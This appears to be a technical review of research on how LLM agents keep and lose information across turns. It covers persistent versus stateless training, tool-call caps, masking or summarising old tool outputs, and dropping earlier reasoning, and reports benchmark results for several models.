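In the main task, Opaque Knapsack, the agent must choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. At first it can get only a list of item IDs. It has to inspect an item to learn its weight, value and class. Some classes are forbidden, but the agent doesn't know which. The score is the value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value, or zero if the choice exceeds the weight limit. To choose well, the agent needs a table of the items it has inspected.

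May and colleagues collected two solutions to each of 1,000 instances of the task, one under each contract, and kept an instance only if both solutions passed the same quality checks. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent examples and another on the stateless ones. In the persistent examples, a table can stay in a variable until the agent needs it, whereas in the stateless examples the agent prints the information, rebuilds it from the transcript or fetches it again.

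The researchers tested both agents under both contracts on 25 new instances with 40 to 65 items each. An agent had up to 40 turns and could run one program per turn. Because a program can inspect items in a loop, a single turn can contain dozens of tool calls.

The researchers also varied a cap on the number of tool calls in one program. When a program reaches the cap, the system stops it before the next call. Its printed output stays in the context, but its variables survive only under the persistent contract. Building the table takes about 50 calls, so a program can normally finish it under a cap of 80, but a cap of 25 interrupts the work. The training examples came from runs with a cap of 25, so the agents were trained under the tighter limit.

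### Scores in all four conditions

| Training | Deployment | Score, cap of 80 | Score, cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With a cap of 80, the main effect of the missing variables on the persistent-trained agent was extra computation. It used 162,000 tokens per attempt, 4.4 times as many as with persistence, and an average of 3.8 turns per attempt ended in a missing-variable error. It could still rebuild its whole table inside one program and choose from it. The loss in score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.32.

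With a cap of 25, the loss was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.71. Token use rose to 498,000 per attempt.

Not all of that loss comes from the mismatch. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. They express the agent's average result as

$$\text{result} = \text{ceiling of the harness} - \text{mismatch of the model}$$

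The ceiling is the best result any model could get with that harness, and the mismatch is what this model loses through poor decisions. A new harness can change both, so testing one fixed model with two harnesses doesn't separate their effects.

The stateless-trained agent provides a partial check on how much matched training helps. With a cap of 25 and no persistence, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the persistent-trained agent, so matched training recovered 0.19 of the 0.59 loss. Most of the loss remained: 0.40, which is the difference between the two agents' scores when each runs under the conditions it was trained for.

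Running out of context may explain part of this remainder. With the tighter cap and no persistence, the stateless-trained agent made about 540 model calls over the 25 instances, and 260 of them failed because the transcript exceeded the model's input limit. Printing information protects it from a reset but uses up context, and developers truncate histories to limit context use.

### How the cap turned extra work into failure

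Suppose an instance has 60 items. Listing them takes one call and inspecting them takes 60, so a cap of 80 calls lets the agent build the whole table in one program. With a cap of 25, the system stops the program after the listing and 24 inspections. If state persists, those 24 records are still in a variable, and the agent can continue with item 25. Otherwise they are lost, so the agent lists the items again and inspects the same 24.

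The transcripts show this loop. In an average attempt, the agent trained with persistence but run without it requested the item list 30.8 times and made 681 inspections, about 22 per list request. It inspected only 25.7 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. It reached the turn limit in 23 of the 25 attempts.

The total number of calls was not the problem, because 40 turns of 25 calls allow 1,000 calls. More turns didn't help either, as the agent scored 0.076 with 40 turns, 0.058 with 80 and 0.088 with 160 on 20 of the instances. Most of the longer attempts ran out of time despite a higher time limit, so an agent with unlimited time and context might eventually recover.

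Without persistence, the agent had often seen enough items by the end to do fairly well. The best selection from the items it had inspected was worth 0.71 of the optimum on average, compared with 0.83 with persistence. But it achieved only 0.09 of the value available in the items it had inspected, compared with 0.80 with persistence. Most of the loss therefore came after inspection, when the agent had to work out which classes were allowed, choose the items and take them.

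The agent could have escaped the loop by printing each record as it inspected the item. The printed records would have survived the interruption and the reset, so its next program could have started at item 25. Its training examples gave it little reason to learn to print records, because the variables had always persisted to the next turn. RL under history truncation should encourage the agent to fetch data again, but this helps only if the agent can use the results before they disappear.

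History truncation could cause a similar loop. Suppose the shop's agent has to compare the prices of five replacement kettles. It looks up each price separately and can read only its three latest tool outputs. When it looks up the fourth price, the first disappears. If it looks up the first again, the second disappears. Repeated lookups will never put all five prices in its context at once, so it has to write them down or keep a running note of the cheapest. This follows from how the window works, but May and colleagues did not test it. It suggests checking the window size against how many outputs a decision needs at once, as well as how far back they are.

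### Why did persistence hurt the stateless-trained agent?

The stateless-trained agent's score fell from 0.51 without persistence to 0.23 with it at a cap of 80, and from 0.26 to 0.12 at a cap of 25. Extra variables don't make the task harder, since an agent can ignore them. The truncation-trained Agent World Model agent also did worse when it got its full history back.

A longer transcript doesn't explain the drop at the cap of 80. With persistence, about 29% of the agent's model calls failed, nearly all because the transcript was too long. Without persistence, the agent scored higher even though 41% of its calls failed.

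The stateless-trained agent's low scores under persistence could come from the prompts as well as from the persistent variables. The prompts, which an earlier version of May and colleagues' study reproduces, changed along with the contract. Under persistence, they included instructions never to import a library again or paste code from earlier steps. The agent had learned to do both in stateless training, because its code would not work otherwise.

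The earlier version also measured how often agents reused old variables, on 100 instances with 80 to 120 items. When state persisted, the persistent-trained agent used a variable from at least two turns earlier an average of 1.11 times per attempt. The stateless-trained agent never did, and it imported its libraries again at every step although they were still loaded. This comes close to measuring reliance, and it suggests that an agent trained without persistent state may ignore it when it becomes available.

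In that version, ignoring the variables increased computation but did not lower the score. The stateless-trained agent used 54,665 tokens per attempt with persistence, compared with 18,612 for the persistent-trained agent. It scored 72.5% with persistence and 67.7% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large drop in the later version may therefore depend on details of the set-up, whereas the training examples more directly explain the failure to use old variables.

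Telling the agent about the change was not enough to make it adapt. In the earlier version, when the agent trained with persistence ran without it, its instructions said that variables would disappear, and a status message after every turn showed that none remained. About 80% of its attempts still contained a missing-variable error. No such errors occurred in the other three conditions.

### Repeating the experiment

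May and colleagues repeated the main test with the same Qwen3-8B agents, then trained agents from two other base models. The table shows how much lower the persistent-trained agent scored without persistence.

| Agent | Loss, cap of 80 | Loss, cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first run | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, second run | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.58 |

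The large loss at the tighter cap appeared every time. At the looser cap, the intervals for the second run and for Mistral include zero, so the mismatch may reduce quality only slightly or not at all when the agent has room to rebuild its table.

Overall, the first run and its replications give no good reason to prefer mismatched training for a stateless deployment. With a cap of 80 and no persistence, the persistent-trained agent scored higher in the first run, at 0.61 against 0.51 for the stateless-trained agent. The two were almost level in the second run, and the stateless-trained agent was ahead by 0.18 with Mistral and 0.23 with Llama. Five attempts that ran out of time account for the reversal in the first run.

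The team trained two more pairs of Qwen3-8B agents from different random starting points and tested all three pairs on eight instances. In every pair, tightening the cap increased how much more persistence helped the persistent-trained agent than the stateless-trained one.

### Two control tasks

In Navigation, the agent builds a map of locks, traps and keys. In Rule Diagnosis, it runs tests to discover a hidden rule and revises its hypothesis when a result contradicts it. In both tasks, the agent needs a record of earlier tool outputs, which it revises as results arrive and can't complete in one long loop. May and colleagues trained separate agents for each task and tested them on 16 instances per condition.

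From all three tasks, they conclude that a tighter cap makes the mismatched agent's performance collapse only if the cap interrupts a program the agent meant to finish and the matched agent can resume from its surviving variables while the mismatched agent starts again. The mismatched agent's performance therefore doesn't always collapse on tasks that require a long record.

They also tried saving the variables only after an interrupted program, and only for the next turn. In one version, the agent got a message listing the saved variables, and in the other it got no message. They conclude that saving the variables is not enough, because the agent must also be able to resume. They ran the control tasks and this intervention only on Qwen3-8B, so there is less evidence for the explanation of the failure than for the failure itself.

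### What else differed between the conditions?

The main test used only 25 instances, with one attempt per instance in each condition. That is enough to detect the loss of 0.59, but smaller differences remain uncertain.

The contract also came with its own instructions, status messages and worked examples, so a comparison between persistent and stateless deployment measures their effect as well as the effect of persistence. The effect of the cap is easier to interpret because the researchers could lower it from 80 to 25 without changing the agent or the contract. Different prompts alone can't explain why the loss grew from 0.15 to 0.59.

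The stateless training examples were also about 2.3 times as long as the other agent's, because they had to print and rebuild the table. This doesn't affect comparisons of one agent under two contracts, but it makes comparisons between the two agents harder to interpret. In the earlier version, the program that prepared the training data shortened examples longer than about 16,000 tokens, and could replace old tool outputs with a placeholder. The longest stateless example was just under that limit, so the program probably shortened some of them. If so, the stateless-trained agent also had a small mismatch of the ordinary kind, with some outputs missing in training but present at test time.

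### Changing the whole harness

*Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, reports a similar crossed test for coding agents. The agents fixed between 53.5% and 57.9% of software problems with the harness they had trained on, but only 19.0% to 28.0% with a different one. The harnesses differed in their tool-call formats, tool-output layouts and conventions for each turn. The result shows that an agent's training can be specific to its harness, but not how much of the drop comes from the way the agent stores and reuses information. *Orchard* recommends training with several harnesses.

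An agent can score poorly after such a change even when the new harness is no worse. Mu and colleagues examined new harnesses that looked worse when tested with an already trained model but had a higher ceiling. In every such case, the agent beat the original agent after further training with the new harness. For a deployment that erases variables, the comparable experiment would be to continue training the agent that learned with persistent state under the stateless contract and see whether it learns to print its table.

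## When does removing old tool outputs at test time help or hurt?

Removing old outputs tends to help when most of them are irrelevant, or when keeping them would fill the model's context. It tends to hurt when later steps need exact values from much earlier outputs. One search agent gained 11.7 percentage points from observation masking, while an agent that operates simulated apps lost 19.4 points when it could read only its most recent outputs.

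These experiments remove old tool outputs from a trained model's context without changing its weights. They test removal directly, but they can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of a mismatch with training, because the experimenters didn't control the histories the models were trained on.

### Masking in search agents

In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same search agents with and without masking. Their rule replaces each tool output from before the latest five turns with a placeholder that names the tool and its arguments, but keeps all error messages. DeepMiner uses the same window size. The program also stores every page the agent has found, so the agent can reopen a page after its text has left the context.

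They tested nine models with 4 to 284 billion parameters, mainly on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. They also varied the retriever, the program that finds documents for a query. BM25 matches words, Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings, and AgentIR-4B also uses the agent's current reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Retriever | Model | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, masked | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
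|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% | 48.2% | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% | 66.3% | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| AgentIR | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
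| AgentIR | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. With BM25, the agents found only about half of the relevant documents, and masking old tool outputs raised the scores of three of the four models by 6.2 to 6.6 points. The largest gains came when a better retriever found most of the evidence but the model struggled to pick it out from the rest. When a model answered more than about 70% of questions with its full history, masking changed its score by between −1.1 and +3.8 points.

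Qwen3.6-35B is an exception to the first regime. It gained only 2.7 points with BM25, so a weak retriever doesn't guarantee a gain of about 6. But the same model provides the cleanest evidence for the overall pattern, because its weights were identical with all three retrievers. As the retriever improved, its gain rose from 2.7 to 10.4 points and then fell to 3.7.

The gain from masking shrinks for the most accurate models partly because they have fewer errors left to fix, as when a model already answers 80% of the questions correctly. That isn't the full explanation, because the share of errors removed also varied, from about a third for Qwen3.5-35B to a fifth for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and almost none for GPT-OSS-120B.

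The evidence that masking harms strong models is weaker than the evidence that it stops helping them. Tongyi-DeepResearch's loss was nine questions out of 830. The largest loss in the study was 4.8 points, or five questions out of 103, for GPT-OSS-120B on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that the agents answered by searching the live web. The same model gained 8 points on xBench, another live-web benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model's accuracy with full histories, but that accuracy was similar on the two benchmarks, at 72.8% on GAIA and 70.0% on xBench.

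Some of the pattern also comes from plotting the gain from masking against the full-history score. A lucky run with the full history raises that score and shrinks the gain. On benchmarks with about 100 questions, luck can move a score by several points.

### What masking buys

Tool outputs made up more than 85% of the tokens in the Qwen agents' contexts, so masking old ones frees a lot of space for more searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, masking added between 20 and 92 tool calls per question, but the gains varied. GPT-OSS-120B made almost 69 more calls per question and gained only 0.1 points.

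The averages also don't show that masking changed individual answers in both directions. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it turned wrong. The net gain was 97 questions, which implies roughly 145 corrected and 50 turned wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, masking corrected about as many answers as it turned wrong.

When masking turned a wrong answer right, the agents processed fewer total input tokens than with the full history. When it turned a right answer wrong, they processed many more because they searched again and reopened pages. Some answers would have switched between right and wrong even without masking, because the agents sampled their responses randomly. Running the full-history agent twice would show how many.

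Two smaller experiments suggest that old error messages and exact web addresses are worth keeping. When the program hid old error messages as well, the share of failed page requests rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Replacing exact web addresses with page titles also increased failures, to 20.8% for the smaller model and 26.2% for the larger one. An agent can often reconstruct the gist of an old output from what remains, but a web address or order ID has to be exact.

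Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions masking would rescue from the number of turns, pages and tokens in the full-history run. They scored the predictions by the probability that a rescued case ranks above an unrescued one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-120B, but only 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25. This hints that strong models could benefit from masking on selected questions. The method can't yet be used to decide when to mask, because some of the counts are known only when the run ends and it doesn't predict which answers masking will break.

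### Does low attention mean that an output is unused?

Zhang and colleagues argue that masking old outputs is fairly safe because models largely ignore them. They measured attention in 150 trajectories for each of three Qwen agents. Past reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and past outputs 25.6%, even though the outputs were far longer. The latest output received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each.

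These numbers don't show that the model could do without the old outputs, partly because they cover only the first token of each reasoning step. In the refund example, the model needs the order ID many tokens later, when it fills in the ID field of call 5, so the measurement could miss that lookup.

Averaging can also hide a model's reliance on an old output. A model looks up earlier tokens through many attention heads, and the researchers averaged over all the heads they measured, at least 128 per model. In a model with 128 heads, if one head put all its attention on output 1 and the others put none there, the average would be 1/128, or 0.8%. The researchers report about that level for old outputs, and one head may be enough to copy an ID.

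Information from the old outputs can also reach the model by other routes. Three quarters of the layers in these models use linear attention, which the measurement leaves out. The model also had the old outputs in its context when it wrote its earlier reasoning, so its internal representation of that reasoning can carry facts that the words don't state. Masking removes those facts because the program then recomputes the representation without the outputs.

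The second piece of evidence is which pages the agents reopened. They mostly reopened the page they had just found or the very first one, and rarely a page from the middle. But with the full history, the text of an old page is still in the context, so the agent has little reason to reopen it. Masking made the agents reopen the first page more often, and the increase was larger where masking helped more. They may have been recovering text that masking had hidden.

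Removing an old output and checking what changes tests whether it mattered more directly than measuring attention does, and some old outputs did matter by this test. Masking turned right answers into wrong ones even in the most favourable set-up, and LexiHorizon's evidence audit found that the window had removed support for correct answers.

### Two models of the same size

Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same architecture and number of parameters, but with AgentIR, the older model gained 11.7 points from masking and the newer one 3.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they think taught the newer model to find evidence in noisy histories by itself.

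Training probably explains the difference, since little else differs between the models, but the study did not manipulate it. The newer model may have been trained on longer histories, better search trajectories, or more data of every kind. It was also more accurate with the full history (72.5% versus 62.9%), so masking had fewer errors to fix. The newer model is still sensitive to masking in some settings, since it gained 10.4 points from masking with the middle retriever.

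One could test whether the training history matters by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same search tasks, one with masking and one without, and then testing both with and without masking on each retriever. The copy trained on full histories should gain less from masking at test time if that training taught it to filter its own context. It might even do worse with masking if it learned to depend on the outputs that masking removes.

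### Masking or summarising for coding agents

Summarising is the usual alternative to masking for coding agents. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using the ten-turn window and the summaries described earlier. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
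|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five set-ups, and summaries rarely did better. Solve rates mostly stayed within the margin of error. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant. Without thinking, the same model gained about 3 points from either method. Its full-history solve rate with thinking was only 40.4%, so the 70% threshold from the search experiments doesn't apply to coding.

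Summaries cost more than expected partly because agents ran longer with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

The best window size depended on the program running the model. A ten-turn window worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, another coding agent. OpenHands matched the results of summaries only after the researchers widened the window to 58 turns. They suggest this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful material.

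A hybrid approach masks old outputs first and summarises only when 43 more turns have accumulated. On 50 problems, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone, with a slightly higher solve rate.

### Later evidence on coding agents

Later work suggests that the benefit of masking depends on how tight the context limit is. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five ways of managing the context across four models and four context limits. Managing the context mattered more as the limit tightened, and most of the benefit came from keeping runs from failing because the context was full. *Context Has a Price* (2026) found a similar effect on 115 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, where masking reduced the number of runs that ended at the context limit from 21 to between 4 and 6. The model solved four more tasks with ordinary masking than with the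 full history, and nine more with a variant that masks less often.

That variant, break-even masking, removes outputs only when the expected saving covers the cost of reprocessing the changed text. Many providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed and cached, but a window that moves every turn keeps invalidating the cache. When cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, break-even masking was 46% cheaper than a window that moved every turn. The cost advantage of simple masking therefore depends on the provider's prices as well as the number of tokens.

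*SWE-Master* (2026) argues that coding agents should not discard old outputs, because an agent that loses file contents and error logs from earlier turns must read the files again or invent the structure of the code. *ContextWeaver* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this rereading. Its baseline agent could read the six most recent outputs in full. Its proposed method also kept six, but reserved three places for older outputs that shared files or identifiers with the current step, and replaced the other old outputs with short summaries.

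On 186 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72.6% with this method and 66.5% with the plain window. More than half of the older outputs the method kept were more than six steps old. The agent also repeated earlier read commands less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.2 exact repeats per task, compared with 2.3 under the plain window, and Kimi-K2.5 averaged 6.3, compared with 17.0.

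An agent comparing five kettle prices with a three-output window would keep losing prices and looking them up again. One Kimi-K2.5 run with the plain window got stuck in the same kind of loop. The task required changes to two files. The agent read the relevant parts of both within its first 30 steps, but they dropped out of the window and it searched for them again. It repeated an earlier read command word for word in 33 of its 110 steps, and used its whole budget without editing either file.

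Which outputs the agent keeps seems to matter more than how many. On 42 tasks that each ask for a whole software release, Wu and colleagues changed only how their method filled the three places for older outputs:

| Outputs kept in full | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Chosen by connection to the current step | 31.7% |
| Chosen at random | 22.2% |
| Most recent | 19.0% |
| Plain six-output window, no summaries | 23.8% |
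| Full history | 29.4% |

The summaries were the same in the first three rows, so they can't explain the differences between those rows. A word-matching search for relevant outputs did as well as the connection rule, at 32.5%. On these long tasks, the plain window did worse than the full history, even though full-history agents use up a fixed budget in fewer steps. The ranking was different on a sample of 26 shorter tasks, where the window solved 72.3%, the full history and the hybrid each solved 67.9%, and summaries solved 64.1%.

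Most of these agents could recover a lost output by opening the page or reading the file again. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that earlier studies of context management don't separate information an agent can look up again from information it can't. It also notes that making removed content recoverable didn't improve accuracy in the harness study. The results so far may therefore understate the harm of removing something that exists only once. For example, the shop's agent can look up an order ID again, but not a one-time confirmation code that the customer's bank has already replaced.

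### How far back do agents reach?

A short window would be safe if agents rarely used anything older than a few turns. *ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana et al., 2026) measured how often values from earlier tool outputs reappear in the agent's later writing. Its program extracts distinctive strings, such as identifiers and file names, from each output. When the agent later writes exactly the same string, the program links that step to the first output that contained it.

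During a task, a string counts if it has at least six characters and includes a digit, a capital letter, a hyphen, an underscore or a full stop. Ordinary capitalised words don't count. The order ID 7F-20931 would qualify, so call 5 would be linked to output 1. The product code K12 is too short. The program would also miss the link between "none in stock" and the offer of a refund, because the agent words the fact differently.

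Kashmira and colleagues counted reuse in recorded runs of GPT-4.1 with full histories, using a slightly different definition of reuse. They found 3,174 cases in AppWorld's simulated apps and 335 in a set of 100 tasks that each ask eight factual questions.

| Age of the output when the agent reused its value | AppWorld | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 turns | 22% | 67% |
| 4 to 10 turns | 35% | 21% |
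| 11 to 25 turns | 35% | 12% |
| More than 25 turns | 7% | 0% |

A ten-turn window would have hidden the original output in 42% of the AppWorld cases but only 12% of the factual ones. These rates cover only detected reuses, so they don't measure what share of all outputs an agent uses again.

The count can overstate or understate reliance on old outputs. The program measures age from the first output that contained the string, even if the agent or a later tool has repeated it since. If the shop's agent had copied the order ID into its reasoning one turn earlier, the count would still treat the reuse as four turns old. Repeating a string also doesn't prove that the step depended on the output, as Kashmira and colleagues acknowledge. But their counting rule splits strings at hyphens, so it would miss 7F-20931.

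The effects of removing old outputs are consistent with the distances. The table compares agents that read their full history with agents that kept only the most recent outputs, up to 6,000 tokens. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed for AppWorld and word overlap with the correct answers for the factual questions.

| Model | AppWorld, standard tasks: full / recent only | AppWorld, harder tasks: full / recent only | Factual questions: full / recent only |
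|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.4 / 66.1 | 51.1 / 46.3 | 50.8 / 51.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.5 / 75.6 | 58.3 / 51.3 | 50.4 / 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7 / 81.0 | 77.0 / 57.6 | 56.5 / 55.2 |

Removing old tool outputs hurt all three models in AppWorld, where agents often reuse outputs many turns later, and made little difference on the factual questions. The strongest model had the largest single loss, 19.4 points on the harder tasks, or about 80 of 417. A capable model can make better use of a long history, but it can't recover an e-mail address that has been removed from it. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

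Kashmira and colleagues used the links to decide which outputs to keep. Their system scores each old output by its age, its similarity to the current step, and how often the agent has reused values from it. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to settle a dinner bill among roommates. A contact search at turn 8 returns details for three people. The agent uses two of the e-mail addresses at turns 15 and 16, and at turn 18 it needs the third, which appears nowhere else in the history. Selecting by age or similarity would have dropped the contact list, but the system gave the whole output a higher priority because the agent had already reused one value from it.

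With a 6,000-token limit, the full system kept the needed output in 79.0% of the AppWorld cases where that output was 11 to 25 turns old, compared with 37.7% for a version that selected by age alone. On the standard tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 75.6% with the full system and 77.4% with the complete history. The method depends on the agent reusing some part of an output early, so it would not help preserve the refund's order ID, which the agent first needs at call 5.

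### Outputs the agent can open but doesn't

Some programs save long outputs to a file instead of putting them in the context, and give the agent a pointer or a list of sections so that it can read the parts it needs. This is only analogous to truncation, because the full output remains available, but it separates having access to an output from using it.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Agents had to run simulations to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the agent received the simulation's report in its context, with the middle cut if the report was very long. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could open any section.

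PHREEQC always gives the same result for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check where each attempt at the 137 numeric questions went wrong.

| Model and delivery | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Answered correctly, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, report | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2, report | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
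| GPT-5.2, contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4, report | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had only the table of contents, they computed the right value about as often as they did otherwise, but they saw it and answered with it less often. Accuracy across all questions fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

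A more controlled test confirmed the loss for GPT-5.2. The researchers stopped its recorded runs after the first successful simulation, then continued each one in both conditions without allowing further simulations. The table of contents lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 61.8% (95% interval for the loss: 4.6 to 14.5 points).

The agents were often reading a file other than the report. PHREEQC lets users define a second output file, which gives the same quantities with more digits. With the table of contents, the three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of attempts and usually answered from a file of their own. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut the longer number to 2.750, which was another option, and chose that. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 35 attempts where cutting off digits led to a wrong option, and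 Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it in one of 35.

Telling the agents that the report was authoritative and to take the value from there helped, but telling them to round correctly did not. With the first instruction, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 98.8% of the attempts in which it saw the right value. The problem was unusually visible in these questions because the options often differed only in the last digit. In many tasks, an answer from either file would be equally good.

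This behaviour may not show up in the final score. With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of attempts but had no detectable overall loss, because it also ran more successful simulations, which offset its mistakes. When Zhang, Chundur and colleagues told it to use the report, its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. A developer who compared only the original scores would have concluded that how the report was delivered made no difference.

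## Does keeping the model's earlier reasoning make up for missing tool outputs?

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning only partly makes up for missing tool outputs. Observation masking leaves that reasoning in the context, so a fact the model wrote down is still available after the output it came from is removed. In the test closest to this question, two coding agents that kept their reasoning but lost all except their latest tool outputs solved almost as many tasks as before, though they used more turns to reread files. They solved far fewer when they also lost their earlier reasoning and calls.

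Many applications instead delete the model's earlier reasoning and keep the tool outputs. The harm varies widely between models. One scored up to 23 points lower without its earlier reasoning, while another lost little or nothing. Almost all of this evidence comes from changing what a trained model reads, without retraining it.

### Deleting outputs, reasoning or both

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the history while two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, worked on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Both agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their two latest turns always stayed intact. The table shows how many problems they solved and, relative to runs with the full history, how often they reread the same file contents.

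| Deleted from all older turns | Mini-SWE-agent: solved | Repeated reading | Trae agent: solved | Repeated reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 1.0× | 74.6 | 1.0× |
| Reasoning | 74 | 1.1× | 72 | 0.9× |
| Tool outputs | 69 | 1.6× | 70 | 4.6× |
| Reasoning, calls and outputs | 59 | 2.4× | 43 | 7.5× |

Each agent solved four or five fewer tasks when only the outputs were removed, which could be chance. Removing the reasoning and calls too lowered the totals by another 10 for one agent and 27 for the other. This is what we would expect if the reasoning had been making up for the missing outputs. But the agents in the last row also couldn't see which files they had opened, which may explain some of the extra loss. When a random quarter of the old turns stayed intact, the extra loss disappeared. Both agents then solved about 70 tasks whether the other turns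 lost only their outputs or everything.

The agents still had to work to recover lost outputs when their earlier reasoning was kept. When only the outputs were removed, Trae agent's median run was 73% longer, and 29 of its 100 runs reached the 200-turn limit.

The timing of the deletion mattered even more. When the program deleted each output before the model's next call, Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks and Trae agent solved none. All their reasoning stayed in the context, but it couldn't include information from outputs the model had never read.

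### MiniMax-M2 with and without its earlier reasoning

MiniMax (2025), which develops the M2 model, compared M2's scores when applications sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each request and when they dropped it.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
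| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (web search) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The company published these figures because many users' programs were dropping the reasoning by accident. OpenAI's Chat Completions, a widely used interface for calling models, had no way to send reasoning back at the time. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications that used it still left the reasoning out.

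MiniMax doesn't say how many times it ran each benchmark. The SWE-bench difference is 11 problems out of 500, which could be chance, but the τ²-bench difference is too large to be chance. The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes an ablation that removes the reasoning from earlier turns before each model call but keeps the tool calls and outputs. It reports "consistent gains" from keeping the reasoning but gives no figures. It also lists software engineering among the tasks that gained most, whereas software repair gained least in the 2025 comparison.

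MiniMax itself doesn't always keep the reasoning. In its BrowseComp tests of a later version, M2.7, the program deleted all of the model's replies and all tool outputs once a run had used 30% of the maximum context. M2.7 scored 77.8, which shows that a search agent can do well after its earlier reasoning and tool outputs are deleted. There was no comparison run that kept the reasoning, so the score doesn't show whether deleting it helped.

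### Smaller effects in other models

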